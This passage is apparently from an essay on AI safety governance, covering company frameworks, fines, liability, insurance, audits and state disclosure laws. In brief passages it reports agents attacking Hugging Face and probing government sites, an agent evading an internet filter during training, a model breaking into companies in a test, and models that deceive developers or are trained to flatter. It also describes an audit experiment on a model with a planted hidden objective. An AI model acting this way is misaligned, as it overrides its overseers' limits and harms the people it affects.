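Outsiders can't observe most of this work, but they can read what developers have promised. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each of the 780 scores, they gave the relevant quotations, their reasons and a suggestion for improvement.

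Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how large they are and how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
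| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is in charge and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

The scores in the last row are the hardest to excuse, because appointing a risk officer or asking internal auditors to check the safety work requires no scientific discovery. Most of the companies scored zero for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. By contrast, companies can fairly say that nobody knows how to calculate the risk from a future AI system, and even the best practices in that area reach only 39%.

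Most companies also scored close to zero for looking for dangers that haven't yet been identified. Their frameworks concentrate on known ones, such as biological weapons and hacking. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, usually because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

For a duty concerning an AI's goals, the most worrying gap is in developers' plans for preventing loss of control. Developers had concrete safeguards against misuse, but for a model that escapes its overseers they mostly offered lines of research. This is honest, since the research isn't finished, but an if-then rule can't do much when the safeguard it calls for is still being researched.

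The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careless company with a long policy might outscore a careful one with a short policy. They also record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and another team might have scored some commitments differently. The criteria follow an earlier scheme from a group led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the study's authors. Anthropic's 34% is therefore not a measure of how safe the company is. The comparison with the peer ceiling is more useful than the raw scores, because the standard is only what some competitor has already promised.

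In December 2025, before Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge in February 2026, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without giving a clear justification. If companies don't publish a list of changes with reasons, a reader can't easily tell whether they weakened a commitment because they learned something or because they were no longer willing to keep it.

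### When safety awareness exists only on paper

One warning sign is language that lets a company keep its promise whatever it does. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Some flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. A developer can keep that flexibility and still name the person who will decide and the evidence that person will consider.

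Several companies also measure their risk relative to what competitors are doing, so the standard shifts as competitors release new models. If each company may release any model that is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, ten releases in a row can add up to a large increase in risk without anyone breaking the rule.

Another bad sign is a promise that only the company can check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run or will see the day it begins. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. That line is hard to draw even in good faith, because a better method of finding errors in a model's code makes the model both safer and better at writing its successor's code.

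The newsletter's author compares the 14-day rule to written instructions for a coding agent. One of his agents twice broke a rule he had written in capitals, and he now prefers software that blocks the forbidden action. Anthropic could do something similar by cutting off its capabilities researchers' access to a new model until the wait is over. An embedded evaluator could then inspect the access logs. According to Rediff, Sellitto has accepted that the rule will need some means of verification.

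Large numbers can also be hard to interpret. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says the postponement helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That suggests the time went into real work, but it also means the company had been running its models on systems with thousands of unfixed problems. An outsider who doesn't know how serious those problems were can't say which of these facts matters more.

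Even a good safety record may not show that the safety work influenced decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may write down an objection after it has made the decision, so that the file shows disagreement that could not have changed anything. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a company such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game if it wanted to. An evaluator can compare the dates of objections and decisions. If all of a year's objections came after the decisions, or none of them changed a decision, the company has probably been documenting its safety work without letting it affect what it builds.

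## Whether praise, blame and money change what builders do

Whether outside pressure changes what developers build depends partly on their motives. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two ways of influencing AI developers. Extrinsic measures are constraints and incentives that affect developers regardless of what they want, such as a law that forbids a design or a grant that rewards one. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build safe AI.

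Most proposals at the time were extrinsic. Baum thought intrinsic measures were at least as important, because people's attitude to a law can determine whether it works. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burnings, because people would burn flags to protest the ban. A ban on publishing model weights might similarly provoke programmers who see open code as a matter of free speech.

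Developers can also resist more quietly, like the reluctant programmers in Yudkowsky's example who write code that only looks modular. Companies can resist incentives too. American environmentalists promoted pollution taxes partly because industry disliked outright limits, but industry has largely managed to avoid the taxes as well.

Baum describes several ways to influence what developers want. One is to cultivate a social norm, since an engineer who sees colleagues she admires delay a launch over an odd test result will find it easier to do the same. Another is to choose a messenger developers respect. AI researchers are more likely to listen to Stuart Russell, who co-wrote their standard textbook, than to a politician. Advocates can also frame the same request more attractively, for example by presenting a month of tests as a way to build a more reliable product. Finally, they can stigmatize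 careless work, so that good engineers are ashamed to join a project known for it.

Norms can also make well-behaved people worse. In a 2007 experiment, researchers told Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more unless the message included a smiling face to show approval. A developer that learns it is safer than its rivals may likewise become less careful unless somebody praises it for being safer.

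Baum had to take most of his examples from other fields, such as environmental protection, because there was little research on AI developers. Hibbard would add that researchers' wishes don't determine what their employers build. But AI companies compete hard for researchers, so a norm that leads some researchers to refuse a job can still make it harder for the company to hire.

### When a fine weakens a norm

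The best-known evidence that a penalty can weaken a norm comes from day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents at ten centres collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels per child (then about $2.70) for coming more than ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

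| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness about doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Perhaps parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and the fine gave them reason to think that a small charge was the worst they would face.

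They don't claim that every fine has this effect, and expect that a very large one would have stopped the lateness. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result with a more carefully designed fine, which it introduced for late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d’une sanction*).

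The town had consulted parents about the fine and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, rather than by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the improvement. But they compared one year with the next, so something else may have changed, and only about 0.6% of pick-ups had been late to begin with, compared with nearly 5% in Haifa.

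Developers differ from parents in ways that limit what we can learn from these cases. A parent pays the fine herself and faces the teacher she has kept late, while a company can pay out of revenue and its managers may never meet anyone they have endangered. The norm in a company depends mostly on what its staff will tolerate. A fine could weaken that norm if managers can answer an engineer's objection by saying they have budgeted for the penalty.

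The point about information probably carries over better. A company that doesn't know how a government would react to a serious accident has some reason to be cautious, but if a law sets a low maximum fine, the company knows the worst that can happen. In August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The equivalent of excluding a child would be to withdraw a developer's permission to train or sell models, which no company could treat as a small charge.

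### What companies did after promising

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, protecting the weights from theft and reporting what the models could do. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked all 16 companies against each one, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases independently and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

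| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%, but it varied greatly between commitments. Companies scored 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although many got full marks only because they don't make models that produce either. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The four indicators for sharing information averaged about 53%. Rewarding outsiders who report faults scored 34%, and protecting model weights scored 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies at zero. (The study's results section gives 22.9% for weights, but only 17% fits the individual scores.)

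The indicators show that companies found some promises easier to keep than others. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information about risks with the government. Only Google and Inflection had published evidence that they gave their trust and safety teams enough authority or resources.

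A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights without telling anyone how, and there are good security reasons not to publish every detail. The study also can't show how much the promises changed what the companies did, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The two-month difference can hardly explain so large a gap, since both groups then had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' practices probably fitted the commitments better from the start. If so, the high scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign.

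The White House created no way to monitor the commitments that AI companies signed, so a company could be praised for signing and then report nothing. One recommendation is that companies report within about six months on what they have done to meet each commitment, and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Whether grades change conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies praise and blame more systematically. A panel of seven experts grades companies on matters ranging from testing to whistleblower protection, using published evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute hopes that making companies easy to compare will create enough reputational pressure to offset the rewards for putting profit before safety. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The three since then gave these overall grades, with numerical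 scores where the institute provides them:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
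| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Seven companies appear in both the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the edition a year later. Their average score rose from 1.40 to 1.47, less than a tenth of a grade. Six of the seven improved, but xAI's score fell enough to cancel much of the gain. The institute has added indicators between editions, and each expert decides how to weight the evidence, so a change this small may not reflect a real improvement.

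A company can improve some of its marks without making any model safer, by answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the institute's campaigns might reasonably do neither. In summer 2026, all nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for preparing to keep control of highly advanced AI. Anthropic, for example, got B+ for the first and D+ for the second. Public pressure may mainly affect disclosure, but the gap may also exist because publishing a document is easier than solving a technical problem.

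Changes in company policy are stronger evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Over the same period, the first four weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. These four were among the highest-graded companies, so good grades didn't stop them from retreating from their most demanding promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

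The institute's president, Max Tegmark, doesn't seem to think grades are enough either. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed the poor results in the winter 2025 edition on a lack of regulation.

An index may still help others who put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues describe research on an older index that grades technology companies on users' rights. Interviews with 11 companies and 14 campaign groups suggested that the index helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy facts.

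A reporter's question can also prompt a company to disclose quickly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google revealed in September 2026, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. The public learned of the break-ins about four months after they happened, and might have waited longer if nobody had asked.

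### What made companies hold back in 2026

Restraint that slows a company down is a harder test of praise and blame than disclosure is. Anthropic's 2023 promise to hold back dangerous models whatever its competitors did was the clearest voluntary commitment to such restraint, and the company withdrew it in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition therefore drove the change, and praise was not enough to preserve the pledge, even at a company that uses its reputation for safety to recruit.

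Companies did not entirely give up the idea of pausing. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each wanted the others, including companies in China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and they did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

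Felstead argues that the possibility of a competition case can also deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if they would win it. Until 2024, American competition authorities had joint guidelines recognising that rivals sometimes need to work together.

OpenAI's pauses were more clearly responses to its own systems' behaviour. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press connected the September pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government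 websites.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public on 28 September, is more encouraging. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and KTVU attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. This is close to what Baum hoped for, since employees who cared about safety objected and the company gave up a planned release. But federal and state officials were already investigating OpenAI over Hugging Face, and another accident would have been very damaging. The researchers may have won the argument partly because their managers feared the consequences outside the company.

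The day after that news, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It followed a summer of incidents and recent calls from OpenAI and Anthropic for compulsory rules. The accord is hard to attribute to fear of a new federal law, because Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Fear of investigators or state laws, or the wish to look responsible, could still have played a part.

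The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including an outside auditor. Whether that matters will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish, and on what happens to a company that fails the audit.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is the hardest case to explain. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 technical employees are moving from work on more capable models to alignment and other safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Their reassignment is better evidence of commitment than the postponement alone, because they can't improve the next model's capabilities at the same time.

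Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after critics campaigned against the company's stock market debut. The timing doesn't show that the campaign caused the delay. Anthropic had planned to start training in November, so it had probably made the decision before the announcement, and perhaps before the campaign. No law required the delay. The company had just raised $81 billion from investors, which must have made a six-week delay easier to afford.

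Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up 8% at $99 around the time of the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, but it counts against the claim that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

Incidents explain OpenAI's training pauses better than criticism or law does. But they are a poor basis for a safety policy, because they produce restraint only after something has gone wrong.

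### Grants and prizes

In 2010 the law professor John McGinnis proposed that governments fund friendly AI instead of regulating it. His model, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, was the American National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards. McGinnis thought expert reviewers could judge technical questions that officials could never write into a rule.

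This resembles the selective support that Yudkowsky favoured in 2001, except that taxpayers would provide the money. Both reflect doubt that an inspector with a checklist can recognise safe work. Applying for a grant gives a researcher a reason to explain her safeguards well, while a company facing an inspection has a reason to say as little as possible.

But a grant influences only developers who need the money. The National Institutes of Health spend a little under $50 billion a year on all their medical research, while Anthropic raised $81 billion in a single share sale. A government would have to offer an enormous grant to change a leading developer's plans, and the most careless developer could choose not to apply. Grants for safety work that also advances AI might speed up the race they were supposed to make safer.

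Public money would do more good where companies have little reason to spend their own. It could pay for research on detecting faulty goals, for the computing power independent scientists need to study large models, and for evaluators who aren't seeking work from the companies they assess. The leading developers already support some outside research through an industry safety fund, which Felstead describes, but they have an obvious interest in which questions the fund supports.

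A prize pays only for success, so the sponsor doesn't have to know in advance which team is best, but it needs a clear way to recognise success. For example, a sponsor could secretly train a faulty goal into a model and reward the first team to find it. Nobody could offer a similar prize for proving that a superhuman system is safe, because the judges wouldn't know how to check the entries. The prize for finding a planted fault also has a weakness, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

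Small rewards can also backfire. Deschamps and Pénin give the example of another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which children collected money for charity. When people already have a good reason to do something, a small payment can replace that reason without being large enough to motivate them. A company that offers its engineers $100 for each fault they report might get fewer reports than one that thanks them and fixes the faults.

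### Why liability runs out

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. One advantage over detailed regulation is that lawmakers don't need to know which precautions work, because the company has a reason to find them and knows its own system best. Liability works less well when the harm is more than the company can pay for, because a company can't lose more than it has.

Suppose that a new model would increase Anthropic's revenue by a tenth. Based on Reuters' figure, that is about $125 million a week, so a six-week delay would cost about $750 million. Suppose also that the model might cause a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. The more the company stands to lose in a catastrophe, the less the delay has to reduce the chance of one to be worth its cost.

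| What the company would lose in a catastrophe | Reduction in risk that makes the delay worth it to the company |
|---|---|
| $10 trillion, the full damage | 1 in 13,000 |
| $1.5 trillion, its value when it went public | 1 in 2,000 |
| $81 billion, the sum it raised from investors | about 1 in 110 |

A delay that reduces the risk by 1 in 5,000 is therefore well worth it for society, but the company would lose money on it. The middle row is probably too generous, because a company's stock market value depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn, and after a catastrophe they would expect very little. Victims could then collect only what was left.

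These figures don't include the value of a lasting lead. If the first company to automate AI research could stay ahead for years, the delay would cost it far more than $750 million, and liability would have even less effect.

One answer is to charge companies for catastrophes they risked but didn't cause. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm in a way that also risked a much larger one. If an agent's break-in did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the $10 trillion catastrophe, the additional charge could be $10 billion. A leading developer could pay that, and would take great care to avoid it. But a court would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, on which experts disagree enormously, and the resulting charge could be either ruinous or trivial.

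Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before anything goes wrong. An insurer with its own money at risk has reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Suppose a company must buy $10 billion of cover, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year if it is careless and 0.2% if it is careful. A fair premium would be $100 million a year for a careless company and $20 million for a careful one, so being careful would save $80 million a year. But the company in the earlier example would earn that much extra in less than five days by releasing its model early.

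Insurers also can't cover the largest losses. The world's reinsurers, the firms that insure insurance companies, have about $700 billion of capital, or about 7% of a $10 trillion loss. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they normally rely on records of past accidents, and there has been no AI catastrophe.

The operator of each American nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Their liability generally ends there. The pool gives each company a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which AI developers have so far lacked. But because liability is limited, the companies have no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that costs $10 trillion than one that costs $20 billion.

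### Telling praise apart from fear of regulation

Companies often face public criticism and the threat of a new law at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one causes a change. The policy changes in the summer 2026 index look more like the effect of law than of criticism, because companies expanded the frameworks that laws were about to require and weakened the pause pledges that no law required. But frameworks also cost much less than pauses, and companies may have chosen the less expensive option regardless of the law.

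To separate these explanations, we would need to see how companies respond when the law requires expensive measures, and whether they take inexpensive ones voluntarily. There is at least one example of an expensive requirement. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. But an order about one model, issued on national security grounds, doesn't show how companies would respond to a general safety law.

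Repeating the study of the White House commitments could help show whether embarrassment leads companies to adopt inexpensive, voluntary safety practices. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and some of them, such as Adobe and Salesforce, don't build the frontier models that new safety laws mainly cover. If companies outside those laws now publish their security practices, embarrassment is a more likely explanation than fear of the laws. If only the companies that the laws cover have improved, the laws are probably the reason.

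The Future of Life Institute could run an even better test. It made 30 recommendations to the nine companies in its summer 2026 index. Next time it could publish a randomly chosen half of its recommendations and send the rest to the companies privately. If companies adopted the published ones more often, publicity would be the likely reason, because the threat of regulation would be the same for both halves. With 30 recommendations, the test would detect only a large effect, and the institute would have to withhold some of its criticism from the public for a while.

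Watching what companies do when a law becomes less likely would also help. If Trump continues to resist federal rules and the companies still admit auditors and delay risky training runs, fear of federal legislation will be a poor explanation for their caution, though state laws and lawsuits could still explain it. The dated decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could settle some cases directly, since they would show whether managers were discussing a bill, a bad headline or a failed test when they decided to stop.

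## Whether a safety rule can be written, checked and enforced

In May 2003, while arguing with Hibbard about regulation, Yudkowsky issued a challenge: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if the government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. It was a fair request, because people can agree that there ought to be a law while having quite different laws in mind, or without having any specific law in mind.

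Hibbard answered Yudkowsky three days later. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, but wrote a draft anyway.

### Hibbard's draft law

The draft covered any machine that learns and can do at least *N* mathematical operations a second. Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10^15, which he thought would leave out most ordinary software but cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Owners of harmless learning programs above the limit could apply for an exemption and accept inspection. A covered machine would be allowed only one initial value, human happiness. A separate program, trained with the help of experts on human behaviour, would judge from people's faces, voices and body language whether they were happy, and the machine would learn to raise that program's readings.

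He described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under the looser one, the government would also license private projects, put inspectors in their design teams, and make the designers prove they had complied. Police would look for illegal projects by watching the supply of chips and recruiting informers, since ambitious projects involve many people, some of whom will fall out. Powerful chips might also be designed not to work together in large clusters without an inspection certificate.

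The enforcement plan is still relevant. Its inspectors resemble today's embedded evaluators, and its certificates are an early version of the hardware verification that Brakel wants governments to fund. But the law's speed threshold is outdated. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that filled many AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, does about 10^15 operations a second, so the law would now apply to one $30,000 chip. Hibbard also suggested banning the open sale of chips a thousandth as fast, which today would include the processor in a good phone.

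Yudkowsky objected to the value in the rule rather than the number. He argued that an AI could satisfy the rule by drugging everyone into looking happy, or by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to do this. An inspector who checked it before then would see contented people and approve the design.

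Hibbard replied that any intelligent machine would form a model of the world that links happiness to family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that a baby starts out liking warmth and milk and ends up loving its mother. He enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The dispute continued for years. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes a later objection from Hibbard that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser too accurate to mistake a microscopic smiley face for a person. That may be true, but a recogniser's accuracy on faces people have shown it doesn't determine how it will score things nobody has seen before. Experience since then supports Yudkowsky. Developers often train one network to predict which answers people will like, then reward a model for answers that network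 scores highly. The model tends to learn to produce whatever the network overrates, including flattery.

Hibbard said the mannequin objection applies to any value defined by something observable. Removing all such definitions leaves the kind of undefined words he had criticised in the Guidelines. So a rule about an AI's goals that is precise enough to enforce will probably be wrong, and making it vague enough to be right is likely to make it hard to enforce.

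Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would achieve safety by eliminating intelligence. A law written by either man would probably forbid the way every leading developer now trains its models.

### Four tests for a rule

Yudkowsky's objections to regulation suggest four questions to ask about any proposal:

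- **Checking:** can a court tell whether a developer obeyed the rule? Yudkowsky doubted that an official could look at a design and see whether it was safe.
- **Effect:** does obeying the rule make anyone safer? His reluctant programmer obeys a law on modular code and gains nothing by it.
- **Theory:** does the rule commit everyone to an idea that may be mistaken? He didn't trust a legislature to choose the right theory of safe goals.
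- **Displacement:** does the rule move the work to less careful builders?

Compliance with Hibbard's draft could be checked reasonably well, because an expert witness could establish which program supplied a machine's rewards. The draft fails in its reliance on theory, because it writes one researcher's idea into law. It would also be ineffective if Yudkowsky was right about the mannequins. Hibbard hoped that treaties would prevent displacement.

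### Requirements for the design

Lawmakers have rarely tried to dictate how developers design an AI. California came close with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled.

That requirement passes more of the tests than Hibbard's did. A court could order a timed shutdown drill and check whether the machines had shut down without needing a theory of goals. The requirement only works on copies the developer can reach, and OpenAI's trouble with its agents' message boards suggests that reaching everything may be difficult. But the example shows that lawmakers can write a sensible design rule if it concerns the controls around a model instead of the model's goals.

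Lawmakers can also require a licence and leave the details to an agency. thezvi, in *RTFB*, examines a model bill of this kind from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. It would create an agency to sort AI systems into four levels of concern:

| Level of concern | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing |
| Medium | Check the system every month for new capabilities |
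| High | Obtain a permit and take various countermeasures |
| Very high | Take further countermeasures |

This proposal answers the 2003 challenge much more fully than Hibbard's two pages. The agency would decide on permits by weighing a set of criteria as a whole, so it could change its mind as the science improved. But that would make it hard for a developer or a judge to say beforehand whether an application should succeed. The agency's staff would also have to judge goal systems, which Yudkowsky thought officials couldn't do.

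### Disclosure

The laws that American states have passed require less. Three states had enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The table compares the first of these, California's SB 53, with New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which requires more than disclosure.

| Law | Training computation that brings a model under it | Start | Largest penalty |
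|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

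These thresholds apply to the total number of operations in a training run, whereas Hibbard's limit applied to operations per second. A machine running at his limit would take more than 3,000 years to reach the Californian threshold.

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

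New York's RAISE Act is similar in its final form, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally gives them 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. Courts routinely apply words like "unreasonable" in negligence cases, so they could in principle have enforced the ban, but a judge would have had to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is reasonable.

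It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but whether the company has followed it depends on what the framework says. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

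A law that holds companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to write vague ones. The attorney general can sue a developer that promises to be able to stop any model within an hour and then takes two hours, but has little to sue over if the developer promised to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found many such phrases even in frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by listing what a framework must contain, including who can halt a training run and on what evidence.

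Definitions matter just as much for reporting incidents. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. As far as is publicly known, the attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody. It might still count under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. But that clause applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions at length.

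The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, gives a discouraging precedent for such arguments. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. The institute thinks defining such terms decides "whether anything is enforceable".

Disclosure laws don't require lawmakers to choose one approach to safety, because each company explains its own. They probably push little development elsewhere, since a report costs a company far less than a delay. But disclosing a danger reduces it only if somebody acts on the information. In June, Amodei wrote that he welcomed policymakers' recent steps but worried that they were at least a year behind AI's progress.

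The penalties alone won't do much to deter violations. In the earlier example, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $750 million. To take away what the company gained by not waiting, California would have to prove 750 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

### Outside audits

An audit should have more effect than a company's report on itself because an outsider does the checking. Lawmakers took up this idea in Illinois's SB 315 and in two Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The more ambitious SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

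The defence in SB 813 rewards companies for seeking certification, but it makes a lot depend on the certifier's judgement. If several certifiers compete for customers, a developer can choose the one most likely to approve it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose mortgage securities they rated were paying them. A state could assign the auditor instead of letting the company choose, and could bar auditors from taking jobs with a company they had recently examined. These rules would address part of Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired.

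A court can tell much more easily whether an audit took place than whether it was any good. An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 suggests that an audit's quality depends partly on what the auditor can examine. The company's researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The sample is tiny, but an audit law should surely specify the auditor's access as well as require an audit.

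A rule that requires an audit also has to specify what happens if the auditor finds a problem or runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the deadline were 30 days and a proper evaluation took 45, developers could legally release every model before CAISI had finished evaluating it.

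If a release needed CAISI's approval instead, an understaffed agency would hold up every developer, including the careful ones. The better default depends on whether it is worse to delay a safe model or to release a dangerous one. The deadline seems right for a model that writes advertisements, but I would rather the law made the developer wait for approval if the model might automate AI research.

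### Risk assessment backed by large fines

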